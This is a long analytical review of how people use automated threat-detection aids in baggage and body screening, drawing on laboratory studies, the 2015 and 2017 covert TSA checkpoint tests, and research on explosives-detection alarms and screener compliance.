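Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley then applied the method to luggage in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022). Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, both alone and with text advice that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the coin-toss rule, the worst in the comparison. In the example, a person who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid would have a d′ of 2.4, better than working alone but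 well below the aid's 3.0. The participants' results were similar across three experiments that varied when the advice appeared, how certain people were about what the target would look like, and how common knives were.

*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that, as in luggage screening, people using an automated aid to decide whether two faces matched came closest to the least efficient rules.

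The laboratory setup may explain some of this shortfall. The aid in the dot task drew its scores from random numbers, so pictures that were hard for people were no harder for the aid. In real screening, both the software and the screener may miss a knife that lies edge-on or behind a laptop. The more their errors overlap, the less even a perfect user could gain from the aid.

### Under-use and omission errors together

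These results complicate the test for over-reliance, which compares how people perform with and without a machine on the cases it gets wrong. The person in the example finds 84% of knives without the aid. With the best use of its yes-or-no advice, the same person would find 99% of the knives it flags but only 38% of those it misses. The aid makes this person much worse at finding the knives it misses, even though the person is using it perfectly and makes far fewer errors overall.

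A person who instead shifted the criterion only as far as the participants in the dot task did would miss about 34% of the knives that the aid did not flag, twice as many as without the aid, and would dismiss about 6% of correct alarms, when 1% would be ideal. This person gives the aid too little weight, but an experimenter who looked only at the unflagged knives would diagnose automation bias.

To establish over-reliance, researchers therefore have to show not only that people did worse when the aid was wrong, but also that they gave its advice more weight than its accuracy justified. The 38% applies only where half the bags contain a knife and a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Where a miss is much worse, a good user would keep searching harder after an all-clear.

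### Reliability and the value of the human

People waste more of an aid's potential benefit when the aid is good. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not, but people's use of the 60% aid came closest to ideal.

The formula for optimal weighting explains this. An unbiased aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of only 0.5, and adding it to a person with a d′ of 2.0 gives an ideal d′ of 2.06, so ignoring the aid barely reduces performance. An aid that is right 96% of the time has a d′ of 3.5 and would raise the ideal to 4.0, so the same reluctance to follow it leaves performance much further below the ideal.

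Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found results more favourable to people. Graduate students at Tsinghua University searched simulated subway luggage, in which 30% of bags held a forbidden item. With a yes-or-no alarm, their sensitivity (d′) was higher than the aid's by about 70% when the aid was right 70% of the time, by 41% at 80% reliability, and by 11% at 90%.

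The human contribution shrank as the aid improved but did not disappear. However, each reliability group had only six students and nobody worked without the aid, so it is unclear how much of the ideal gain they achieved. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the aid, reasoning that he had probably misunderstood or disregarded the instructions. But participants in the dot experiments normally did worse than the aid, and excluding such people may make the combination of human and aid look better than it is.

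### False alarms, misses and easy mistakes

The joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms do more damage than misses, because false alarms weakened people's response to both the aid's alarms and its silence. Some later evidence also suggested this, even when the two kinds of error were equally easy to see. One possible reason is that people prefer an aid that signals a threat about as readily as they would. Someone reluctant to answer "threat" might find an aid that alarms too readily particularly irritating.

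Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used simulated baggage screening to test whether it matters if an aid's bias matches its user's. They varied the points for each kind of answer to make participants cautious, neutral or quick to answer "threat", and paired them with an aid prone to either misses or false alarms. Matching the aid's bias to the participant's made no difference. Participants reported threats faster with the miss-prone aid, but neither speed nor accuracy showed that false alarms were generally more harmful than misses.

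This is weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect at airports, because people have little reason to ignore an aid whose alarms are usually correct. Bartlett's thesis gives the aid's reliability as 95%. If half the bags contained a threat and every error was a false alarm, 91% of its alarms would still have been correct.

Users' trust in an aid may depend more on how obvious its mistakes are than on whether they are misses or false alarms. When an aid fails on a target that people find easily themselves, they tend to trust it less on difficult targets too, where they most need help. Users could therefore lose confidence in a detector that marks an umbrella as a gun, even if it were better than they are at finding hidden guns.

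### A weaker aid under time pressure

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, examined an aid that was less accurate than its users. They analysed data from 45 novices who looked for guns and knives with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. The novices saw each whole image for a fifth of a second and then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag the novices searched.

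In half the trials, a red or green signal gave the aid's advice. Half the bags in each block of 60 contained a weapon. The aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon per block, so it was right 85% of the time. The novices judged 88.3% of bags correctly without the aid and 86.3% with it.

The averages that Rieger and colleagues report show that this loss came from false alarms. The novices found 90% of the weapons with or without the aid, but their false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 17% with it. Unless green signals caused false alarms, the novices must have answered "threat" on at least 29% of the bags that the aid wrongly flagged, compared with 13% without its advice. These commission errors do not by themselves show over-reliance, because a person of average ability who made the best use of this aid would still have accepted about a quarter of its wrong alarms.

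Rieger and colleagues conclude that an aid may not improve performance unless it is better than the person using it. This describes how people actually use aids, but better use of the same aid could have helped. The aid made many errors because it had a low threshold, but its sensitivity (d′) of 2.59 was slightly higher than the novices' average of about 2.4. A novice of average sensitivity who adjusted ideally to the aid's red and green signals would have reached a d′ of about 3.0 and judged about 93% of bags correctly.

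The experiment provides little evidence about omission errors, because the aid missed only two weapons per person, both near the end of a block. However, people stopped searching harmless bags earlier when they had the aid. Novices always uncovered more of a harmless bag than of one with a weapon, since they stopped once they found something, but with the aid this difference shrank from 22 to 18 percentage points of the image. Stopping early would also lead them to miss a weapon in an unsearched corner of a bag with a green signal.

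Time pressure also reduced accuracy. Novices with 10 seconds judged 90.4% of bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for those with 5 seconds, mainly because the second group missed more weapons. Earlier studies had found that people under severe time pressure follow an aid more, which can improve their results if the aid is more accurate than they are. Rieger and colleagues did not find this effect, perhaps because 5 seconds was not short enough or because the novices had little to gain from this aid.

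### Students and certified screeners

A student who has practised for ten minutes may not use an aid as a professional would. Chavaillaz and colleagues tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students on the same 265 images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid and could set it to stay off, flag the whole bag or frame the suspect item. The aid was right 75% of the time and never passed a bag that contained a weapon. Its errors were false alarms and miscues, in which it framed a harmless item instead of the weapon in the bag.

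The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49, while the screeners' rose only from 2.29 to 2.33. This suggests that novices benefit more, though the difference between the two gains fell just short of statistical significance. The screeners also had less room to improve, because guns and knives are among the easier items for them to detect. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), an aid that detected explosives did help professionals, and it helped the less experienced ones most.

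Although d′ did not change, the screeners did respond to the aid. Both groups became more willing to answer "threat", although the discussion by Chavaillaz and colleagues describes the opposite shift. Their averages for sensitivity and criterion imply that screeners found about 84% of the weapons with the aid and 76% without it, while the aid raised their false alarm rate from 6% to 9%, a trade-off that an airport might welcome.

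Screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms and students with 58%. This difference could reflect skill rather than greater deference, because skilled people agree with correct alarms when they find the weapon themselves. If half the aid's errors were false alarms, screeners who never looked at its advice would have agreed with about 62% of its alarms and students with about 41%, a difference at least as large as the one observed. The two groups' ratings of how much they trusted the aid did not differ reliably.

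Both groups rejected many correct alarms. The aid flagged every bag that contained a weapon, yet screeners who had it missed about 16% of those bags and students about 33%. Three of the 15 screeners kept the aid switched off, and in some bags it framed the wrong item, which explains some of these misses. Nobody had told the participants that the aid never missed a weapon. Following every alarm would have caught all the weapons but also led to many more false alarms. Because the aid never missed, the experiment could not show whether professionals make fewer omission errors than students.

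Research outside airports gives some reason to expect less automation bias when experts do tasks from their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people working with AI advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did a task from their own field. Most of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, or experts doing an unfamiliar task. Where experts showed the bias in their own field, the evidence for it was much weaker.

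Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no reason to care about a task put in less effort and accept whatever the AI recommends. That would apply to many student experiments, though the points in the dot task did not noticeably improve people's use of the aid. The survey compares studies with different tasks, so it cannot isolate the effect of expertise, and none of the evidence comes from X-ray screening. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that searching images is tiring and can lead people to look only at what the AI highlights, which could affect professionals too.

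Students in experiments and screeners at airports also have different experience with alarms. When half the bags contain a threat, an unbiased aid that is right 93% of the time is also right in 93% of its alarms. Students who dismiss an alarm are therefore usually wrong, and they learn this immediately if the experiment gives feedback. Airport screeners who dismiss an alarm are usually right, because threats are rare.

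## US body scanners and the covert tests of 2015 and 2017

In 2015 and 2017, undercover investigators tested Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints at US airports, where body scanners search passengers for hidden objects. According to leaks, most of the test weapons and fake bombs got through. This could have happened because officers trusted the scanners too much, because the scanners missed the items, or because officers searched passengers badly after a correct alarm.

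### What the officer sees

Early body scanners sent an image of the passenger's body to an officer in a separate room, who searched it for hidden objects. Many passengers objected to strangers seeing them nearly naked, and in 2012 Congress required TSA to use software instead. The software, called automatic target recognition, analyses the scan without anyone seeing the image. A screen beside the scanner shows the same generic outline of a person for every passenger, with a box marking any part of the body where the software finds an anomaly. If it finds none, the screen shows an all-clear.

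After an alarm, an officer may pat down the marked area and in some cases test for traces of explosive, according to *TSA Could Better Ensure Detection* (Sherman, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office. Unlike the operators who cancelled true alarms on the first bomb detectors, the officer cannot judge from an image that an alarm is false. But a hasty pat-down that misses a real threat has the same effect as cancelling a true alarm.

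After an all-clear from a body scanner, the officer sees only a generic outline, which looks the same whether the passenger is harmless or the software has missed something. When the software in a cabin-bag scanner misses a bomb, the screener still has an X-ray image to search. The officer at a body scanner has no such image, though they may notice a bulge in the passenger's clothing, or a random check might happen to pick that passenger.

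### The leaked figure and the official findings of 2015

The best-known failure rate comes from ABC News, which reported on 1 June 2015 that investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA in 67 of 70 tests. The House Committee on Homeland Security reprinted the article in *Aviation Security Challenges* (2016), the record of a July 2015 hearing. ABC News gave the rate as 95% and the committee's chairman gave it as 96%, for the same 67 failures. The article's sources were unnamed officials briefed on work by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. Sheila Jackson Lee, the congresswoman who put the article in the record, described the figures as alleged preliminary findings of a review still under way.

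The Inspector General, John Roth, never published a failure rate. Roth (2016) told the Senate that the results were classified as secret. At a November 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *TSA* (2017), he publicly called the results "disappointing and troubling" and confirmed that significant breaches had occurred. These remarks are consistent with a failure rate of 96% or a much lower one.

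Roth said that his auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, with consistent results at all of them. Technology, procedures and people had all failed. Earlier covert tests, including TSA's own, had given very similar results.

Roth also said that the testers were auditors without specialised knowledge who behaved like ordinary passengers. ABC News had attributed the tests to "Red Teams", and John Pistole, a former head of TSA, had in 2013 described such testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. If Roth is right, TSA could not blame the failures on unusually skilled testers.

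GAO's *TSA Updated Screener Training to Address Risks* (2020) dates the eight-airport tests to April and May 2015, before the leak, so they are probably the tests that ABC News reported, although its article mentioned failures at "dozens" of airports. Roth's office issued its report on the tests in September, and a passage that a congressman read out at the November hearing dated the tests themselves to September, which would place them after the leak.

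TSA and the Inspector General disagreed about how much the tests had covered. Peter Neffenger, who took over TSA that July, argued that they examined only one part of a system that also includes intelligence, watchlists and air marshals. Roth replied that his office had tested the whole checkpoint, including how machines, people and procedures worked together. Both can be right, but only the checkpoint is relevant to whether officers relied too much on a scanner.

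### What 67 failures in 70 tests could mean

If officers found test items only after an alarm, then

share of items caught = (share of tests with an alarm) × (share of alarms after which officers found the item)

The leaked figure puts the left side of the formula at 3/70, or about 4%. The same kind of formula isolated the operator's part in the San Francisco trial of the 1990s because the National Research Council had published results for the machine alone. Nobody has published machine-only results for the 2015 tests, so the same 4% is consistent with very different divisions of blame between machine and operator.

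| Tests with an alarm | Items missed by the machines | Items missed by officers after an alarm | Share of alarms after which officers found the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 63 | 4 | 43% |
| 35 | 35 | 32 | 9% |
| 63 | 7 | 60 | 5% |

In the first row, perfect pat-downs would have caught only four more items, whereas machines that alarmed in every test would have raised the number caught from 3 to 30 with no improvement in the pat-downs. In the last row, the software works well and the pat-downs are nearly worthless. Roth told the Senate that his office had designed the tests to evaluate both the target recognition software and how well officers resolved threats, so the classified report may well show how the failures were divided between the two.

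ABC News described only one of the tests. A tester set off a metal detector, and officers patted him down but did not find the fake explosive he was carrying. Because the officers searched him in response to the alarm, they did not make an omission error or dismiss the alarm outright. The case also provides no evidence about body scanners, since the alarm came from a metal detector.

Other testers may never have reached a body scanner. To shorten queues, TSA was then sending randomly chosen passengers, at the peak about 14% of daily travellers, through its expedited lanes. Roth said that testers picked for these lanes went through a metal detector, which cannot detect a non-metallic explosive. Any such explosive that got through would count as a failure of the checkpoint, even though neither the target recognition software nor an officer's trust in it was involved. Neffenger ended the random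 selection in September 2015.

### The 2017 tests

The DHS Inspector General's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Its unclassified summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports weaknesses in both the officers' performance and the equipment. According to ABC News, DHS said that procedures were also at fault and that the Inspector General had made eight recommendations, but it kept the findings classified.

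The 80% failure rate often quoted for the 2017 tests is weaker evidence than the 2015 figure. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reports that ABC News asked an unnamed source whether the rate was 80%, and the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." The answer came with no count of tests or failures. The two figures don't establish that the failure rate fell from 96% to 80%, because the second is vague and the two rounds of tests may have differed in difficulty.

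### TSA's explanation

After the 2015 tests, a team of DHS and TSA staff looked for the causes of the failures. *Statement of Peter Neffenger* (2015) summarised the team's initial conclusions for Congress. Officers had not learned the limits of their equipment, did not always resolve alarms properly, and had too many complicated procedures to remember. Managers had put speed ahead of security.

Neffenger told the November hearing that TSA had expected officers to memorise 3,100 tasks and 88 forms of pat-down, which he called impossible. He said most of the 38 measures used to judge checkpoint managers concerned waiting times, and airlines' fees for checked bags had led passengers to bring more and fuller bags through the checkpoint. Under this pressure, he said, officers concentrated on clearing passengers instead of resolving the alarms those passengers had set off.

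He also said that TSA had not explained to most officers what the machines could and could not do until the retraining, when it "actually told them how the equipment works". He contrasted this with his military service, where nobody had handed him equipment and left him to work out how to use it.

Neffenger denied that the failures were mainly the scanner's fault. He wrote that body scanners performed to their specifications when officers maintained and used them properly. But a scanner can meet its specification and still miss items it isn't required to detect, and in the same statement he also listed the technology's limitations and its detection standards among the causes. TSA was still retesting the scanners at the airports in question when he wrote this. Roth, who had the test results, named technology among the failures without qualification.

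The explanation may be right, but TSA was reviewing its own conduct, and its new head could blame his predecessors' priorities more easily than equipment the agency still depended on. TSA published no evidence, for example, that officers failed more tests when queues were long or that those who understood the scanner did better.

### The retraining

TSA put every officer through a course called "Mission Essentials – Threat Mitigation" between late July and the end of September 2015. It covered the terrorist threat, the weaknesses the tests had exposed, and the officer's role in resolving alarms. Airport managers finished their version in mid-October. An illustrated guide of about 25 pages replaced the long list of procedures, and officers began practising pat-downs at least once per shift.

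TSA also brought back hand-held metal detectors for resolving alarms and increased random testing for traces of explosives. Random tests can catch a passenger whom the scanner has wrongly cleared. Retraining officers to respond to alarms does not help in those cases, because the scanner has raised no alarm.

From January 2016, new officers trained at a central academy in Georgia instead of at or near their home airports. GAO reported in 2020 that TSA had identified 62 risks between May 2015 and June 2019 that might call for a change in training, and had made changes in response to 56 of them. These figures do not measure whether officers caught more test items afterwards.

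TSA's own covert tests cannot settle that either. In *TSA Improved Covert Testing* (2019), GAO reported that the TSA office responsible for testing officers' performance had been unable to ensure the quality of its results. Another TSA office had found nine weaknesses through covert tests and submitted them to a process that TSA began in 2015 to fix such problems. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of the nine through that process, and it had sometimes taken up to seven months to decide which office should begin the work.

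### Was it automation bias?

Body-scanner officers depend on automation, and when the software misses a weapon, the officer usually does too. TSA's procedure, rather than the officer's judgement, makes the software's result final, so an officer who sees an all-clear has almost nothing left to check. The miss therefore only resembles an omission error. Even a perfectly attentive officer who knew the scanner's weaknesses would let most of the same passengers through unless the rules allowed further searches.

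Officers could still rely too much on an all-clear in a narrower sense, by ignoring something odd they notice under a passenger's jacket because the scanner found nothing. Neffenger's remarks about training make this plausible, since people who do not know what a machine can miss have less reason to doubt it, and teaching users a system's limits is a common remedy for over-reliance. But no published result compares officers who received an all-clear with officers who screened the same passengers without a scanner result.

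Ignorance of the equipment could also have caused failures unrelated to excessive trust. An officer who does not realise that the scanner responds to many kinds of object might find a harmless item at the marked spot and stop searching. An officer might also operate the scanner incorrectly, so that it misses something it would normally detect. Neffenger mentioned improper use of the equipment but kept the details for a closed session.

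Of the rival explanations, poor pat-downs are the best supported by public evidence. Besides the case it described, ABC News mentioned a 2013 test at Newark in which an investigator with a fake bomb got through a pat-down undetected. Jennifer Grover of GAO told the November hearing that poor pat-downs after scanner alarms were a known and continuing problem. This evidence shows that officers sometimes missed test items during physical searches, but not how many of the 67 failures happened that way.

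Time pressure could explain the poor pat-downs. Officers did well on their annual tests, which they usually knew about in advance, so many could apparently do the work when they tried. This fits Neffenger's account of hurried staff, but it fits equally well with officers having stopped expecting to find anything. An announced test may also be easier than a covert one.

The public evidence does not support calling the 2015 failures automation bias. It shows that the checkpoint often failed and that some pat-downs failed after an alarm, but how many times the scanners missed an item remains secret, and the number could be large. Even a complete count of those misses would not show that officers relied too much on the scanners, because officers had so little opportunity to disagree with an all-clear.

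### False alarms and who receives them

Grover also raised the possibility that officers who are used to many false alarms begin to think there may be nothing there when the scanner alarms. At a body scanner, this cry-wolf effect would appear as a careless pat-down, since the officer cannot cancel the alarm on the screen. She offered no measurements, and TSA did not then know how often its scanners gave false alarms across all airports.

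Later figures suggest that false alarms were very common. Sherman reports a 2022 assessment in which about 52% of passengers were patted down. Some of these pat-downs may have had other causes, such as random selection. But if half of all passengers set off the scanner and one in a million carried a bomb, at most one alarm in 500,000 would be correct. In 2023, TSA installed new software at about 340 airports, and in preliminary results from 20 of them, the share of passengers patted down fell to 25–27%.

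This change could have tested the cry-wolf effect. If false alarms make officers careless, officers with the new software should find a larger share of the test items that set off an alarm. Comparing overall detection rates would not be enough, because TSA also expected the new software to detect more threats by itself. GAO's testimony does not report either comparison.

Some passengers set off more false alarms than others. GAO visited four airports and held 12 discussion groups with officers. Officers in every group said the scanners frequently alarmed on certain passengers, including transgender people, people in religious headwear and people with some hair types and styles, such as heavy braids. With the older software, an officer pressed a pink or blue button depending on whether the passenger looked female or male, and the scanner might alarm if the choice did not match the passenger's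 body. The 2023 software was designed to work without those buttons.

These accounts come from a small selection of airports and do not give alarm rates for each group. TSA had not collected the data needed to calculate them. In July 2023 it told GAO that it planned to record the causes of additional screening and analyse how many alarms were false.

A representative of the Sikh Coalition, an American civil rights group, told Congress that Sikhs are virtually guaranteed additional screening because their turbans set off the scanner. If the scanner does flag nearly every turban, an alarm gives the officer almost no information about what is underneath. The officer must still search the passenger, and may come to treat the search as a formality.

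The Sikh Coalition's representative argued that other passengers repeatedly see supposedly neutral technology single out Sikhs, which reinforces the stereotype that Sikhs are dangerous. Passengers influenced in this way would be treating the machine's false alarms as evidence, with no way to check them. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

### Scanners that get worse after installation

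Even a well-trained officer can miss a threat if the screening machine no longer works as well as it did in the laboratory. In 2014, the Inspector General's office found that TSA had no process for identifying why equipment failed covert tests of checked baggage, as Roth later told the Senate. TSA also could not independently check whether installed explosives detection systems still met the required standard.

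GAO described the wider problem in *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019). TSA certified each type of equipment before buying it, and officers regularly calibrated the machines at airports. To calibrate a checked-bag scanner, for example, an officer runs a kit of materials of various densities through it and confirms that they appear correctly on the monitor. This shows that the scanner basically works, but a machine can pass calibration even if its ability to detect explosives has declined.

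When DHS tested a sample of installed equipment in 2015 and 2016, some explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners no longer met their detection requirements. TSA officials blamed inadequate maintenance. These failures are not evidence that body scanners had degraded, but officers sometimes use trace detectors after a body scanner alarms. A faulty detector could lead an officer to release a passenger after a correct alarm and a careful search.

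Body scanners are harder to check because TSA cannot bring live explosives into a working airport, and the scanners are too large to move easily to a laboratory. TSA therefore decided to measure image quality as an indirect sign of detection performance. The test is useful only if TSA knows how poor the image can become before the scanner starts missing explosives, which requires linking image quality to earlier laboratory tests with real explosives.

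By 2026 TSA had fixed part of the problem. In 2020 it adopted a policy of reviewing installed equipment, and in December 2023 it strengthened that policy, with reviews planned every two to three years. GAO accepted that this met its recommendation to develop a process. Its separate recommendation to carry out that process was still open in mid-2026 and marked "partially addressed". TSA had told GAO in February that it had tested image quality on body scanners at airports, but GAO had not yet assessed the results.

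## Professional screeners and explosives alarms on cabin bags

Unlike an officer at a body scanner, a screener of cabin bags can judge from an image whether an alarm is right. When explosives detection systems reached passenger checkpoints, regulators had to choose between letting screeners act on that judgement (on-screen alarm resolution) and sending every flagged bag to secondary search (an automated decision). In two studies relevant to this choice, working screeners dismissed many correct alarms on the explosives they found hardest to recognise.

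### Explosives detection reaches the checkpoint

*Single-View, Multi-View and 3D Imaging for Baggage Screening* (Merks and Schwaninger, 2019) shows how two generations of machine display the same bag. The conventional machine gives one view, while the multi-view machine adds a view from the side and marks its alarms with red frames.

European law gave airports a reason to buy the newer kind. From 1 March 2015, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/187* (2015) let passengers leave laptops in their bags if the airport's equipment met "standard C2" or higher. Aertec Solutions' *New security measures at European airports (II)* quotes the three standards: all explosives detection systems for cabin bags must meet at least C1, screening bags with laptops inside requires C2, and screening bags with both laptops and liquids inside requires C3. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*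 (2015) kept the laptop rule later that year and is still in force, with amendments up to March 2026.

Multi-view machines of standard C2 flag 75–90% of explosives and 6–20% of harmless bags, according to Huegli and colleagues. Depending on how these rates combine, a machine's d′ could be anywhere from 1.5 (75% hits and 20% false alarms) to 2.8 (90% and 6%). CASRA describes C2 machines as having hit rates of 80–90% and false alarm rates of about 20%, which puts them towards the weaker end of that range.

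CASRA reports that by 2021 some multi-view machines with updated software had hit rates above 80% and false alarm rates below 10%. Computed tomography seemed to do better still, and airports and manufacturers estimated that its false alarm rates might soon fall below 5%. *Customising Compliance*, a brochure from Smiths Detection, which makes such scanners, describes computed tomography as the only technology with C3 approval. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) still gave the older ranges for multi-view machines, citing a 2018 paper, so the published figures may lag behind the equipment.

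Airports bought C2 machines partly for speed, because passengers who leave their laptops packed get through the checkpoint faster. A high false alarm rate can cancel that gain. Researchers studied the problem with computer simulations because trying every arrangement at a real checkpoint would take years (CASRA, *Science & Security*, 2018). Sterchi (2019), in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, reports that fewer bags got through the simulated checkpoint as the machine's false alarm rate rose. More bags got through when alarms were resolved quickly and when screeners rarely stopped harmless bags.

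### Screeners with and without the power to overrule

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* reports two experiments that Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues ran with screeners at two international airports. At the time, most countries had not yet widely adopted explosives detection for cabin bags. Across the two experiments, the researchers compared screeners working with no aid, with an aid whose alarms they resolved on screen, and with an automated decision.

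Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the machine improved only their detection of explosives that lacked the other parts of a bomb. Screeners with less than a year in the job got substantially better at finding both with the machine's help. Experience may not explain all of this difference, because the participants also differed in how familiar they were with automated aids.

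Detection was best with the automated decision. It sent slightly more harmless bags to secondary search than the other arrangements did, but Hättenschwiler and colleagues judged the increase acceptable for an airport and recommended that regulators consider this approach.

According to Sterchi's later summary, when screeners resolved alarms on screen, the machine helped only the inexperienced ones, and only with complete bombs. Detection of bare explosives rose only when screeners could not overrule the alarm. Screeners were therefore letting through bare explosives that the machine had flagged, and CASRA confirms that they dismissed correct alarms on a large scale.

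Part of the advantage of an automated decision comes from its design, because every explosive the machine flags goes to secondary search, even if it looks unconvincing on the monitor. At an airport, this helps only if the colleague who opens the bag finds the explosive.

### Three machines compared

The 2018 experiments used a single-view machine. Aviation authorities wanted to know whether screeners would dismiss as many correct alarms from the multi-view machines that airports were installing, and whether fewer false alarms would help. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli (who also publishes as Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners on simulated cabin bags, some of which contained a gun, a knife, a complete bomb or a bare explosive. One group had no aid, and the others used the screen to resolve alarms from one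 of three simulated machines.

The "state-of-the-art" machine resembled the C2 equipment then in use. The "low false alarm" machine was equally good at telling explosives from harmless goods but had a higher threshold, so it flagged fewer of both. The "risk-based" machine was the state-of-the-art machine switched on for only a quarter of bags, as an airport might do using information about passengers and flights, so its hit rate and false alarm rate were about a quarter as high.

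| Machine | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 80% | 28% |
| Low false alarm | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 92% | 48% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 89% | 32% |

The hit rates, false alarm rates, positive predictive values and compliance figures come from an article by Hügli in CASRA's newsletter. The d′ values are calculated from the hit and false alarm rates. The published figures imply that about 8% of the images contained explosives, and the accuracy column (the share of all bags the machine classified correctly) depends on that estimate.

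The choice of machine made little difference with complete bombs. Screeners found between 79% and 88% of them, even though the risk-based machine flagged only about a fifth. They were confident in their own judgement on these bombs and had little left to gain from an aid.

The screeners had much more trouble with bare explosives, which they were less confident about and found less often without help. Both machines with a d′ of 1.9 considerably improved their detection of these explosives. On-screen resolution worked better here than in the result Sterchi describes. The multi-view images may have helped, but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

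Even so, screeners with the state-of-the-art machine ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. The machine flagged 86 out of 100 bare explosives, and the screeners let roughly 43 of those through. If they had found all 14 that it missed, which is unlikely, they would still have caught only 57, compared with 86 for the machine alone. Screeners with the low false alarm machine also caught fewer bare explosives than it had flagged.

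The aid helped most with the targets for which screeners also most often dismissed its correct alarms. The likely cause of both results is that a screener who would overlook a bare explosive without an aid may also fail to recognise it inside a red frame.

Screeners were much better at cancelling false alarms. The state-of-the-art machine flagged four times as many harmless bags as the other two, but screeners stopped about the same share of harmless bags with all three machines. That share was only slightly higher than in the group with no aid. Screeners also accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random.

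### Why accuracy misleads

The risk-based machine missed 79% of explosives but was more accurate overall than the state-of-the-art machine, which missed 14%. About 92% of the images showed harmless bags, so a machine that never raised an alarm would have been about 92% accurate, as accurate as the best of the three.

A buyer who ranked the machines by accuracy would therefore have preferred the risk-based machine to the state-of-the-art one. The screeners' results support the opposite choice, since the two machines with the higher d′ improved detection most. d′ is calculated from separate rates for threats and harmless bags, so a machine does not score well just by raising few alarms when threats are rare.

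Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, predicted how screeners treated alarms better than accuracy did. Screeners accepted 48% of alarms from the low false alarm machine, whose alarms were right half the time, and 28% and 32% from the other two, whose alarms were right three times in ten. Ranking the machines by accuracy gives the same order. But screeners treated the risk-based machine's alarms much like those of the state-of-the-art machine (80% accurate), even though its accuracy (89%) was closer to that of the low false alarm machine (92%).

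Unlike d′, positive predictive value also depends on how rare threats are. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares describes the resulting disagreement between developers and users of US military and homeland security detectors. Developers see a system that performs well in tests, but its operators see mostly false alarms, lose faith in it and sometimes turn it off.

### Probability matching

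Compliance in the 2020 experiment was very close to the positive predictive value. It was 28% and 32% when the value was 0.3, and 48% when it was 0.5. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2019) suggest that screeners were probability matching, particularly on difficult targets, in *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment. Probability matching means responding to alarms about as often as they are correct. Some people instead respond to nearly all alarms or almost none, which psychologists call extreme responding.

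Probability matching is a poor strategy for a screener who cannot tell correct alarms from false ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 alarms are correct and the screener accepts 30 of the 100 at random. On average, the screener accepts 9 of the correct alarms and dismisses 49 of the false ones, making 58 right decisions. Dismissing every alarm would be more accurate, with 70 right decisions. Accepting every alarm would be more secure, because it would catch all 30 bombs instead of 9.

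The close agreement between the percentages is weaker evidence for this strategy than it looks, however, because compliance counts responses to correct and false alarms together:

compliance = PPV × (share of correct alarms accepted) + (1 − PPV) × (share of false alarms accepted)

A perfect screener's compliance equals the positive predictive value (PPV), whether or not they look at the red frames. The screeners in the experiment were far from perfect, but some of the same arithmetic applies to them.

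Suppose that half of the flagged explosives were bare and half were complete bombs, and that screeners with the state-of-the-art machine accepted 50% of correct alarms on bare explosives and 85% on complete bombs. Their overall compliance of 28% then means that they accepted about 11% of false alarms. If screeners with the low false alarm machine had treated each kind of alarm the same way, their compliance would have been about 39%, because more of their alarms were correct. Their actual compliance was 48%, so on these assumptions roughly half of the 20-point difference reflects the mix of alarms, and the rest reflects a greater willingness to accept them.

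The remaining half is at least consistent with the cry-wolf effect. CASRA also reports that screeners ignored correct alarms especially often with the state-of-the-art machine. The San Francisco trial of the 1990s lacked this kind of evidence because it had no second false alarm rate for comparison. However, the machine with the low false alarm rate may have flagged explosives that were easier to recognise, since a higher threshold leaves only the clearest cases. If so, screeners could have accepted more of its correct alarms without trusting it more.

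The risk-based machine gave a quarter as many false alarms as the state-of-the-art machine but had the same positive predictive value, meaning that the same share of its alarms were correct. The compliance figures for the two machines can therefore be compared directly, and they were nearly equal, at 32% and 28%. Screeners seem to have responded to the share of alarms that were false, and hardly at all to the number of false alarms they had received.

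Individual screeners may not have matched probabilities. The average of 28% could mean that everyone accepted about 28% of alarms, or that a few people accepted nearly all of them and the others very few. It would also be rational to demand more evidence when alarms are less often correct if a missed bomb were no worse than a needless search. The screeners may have treated these two errors as too similar in seriousness, rather than misjudged the machine.

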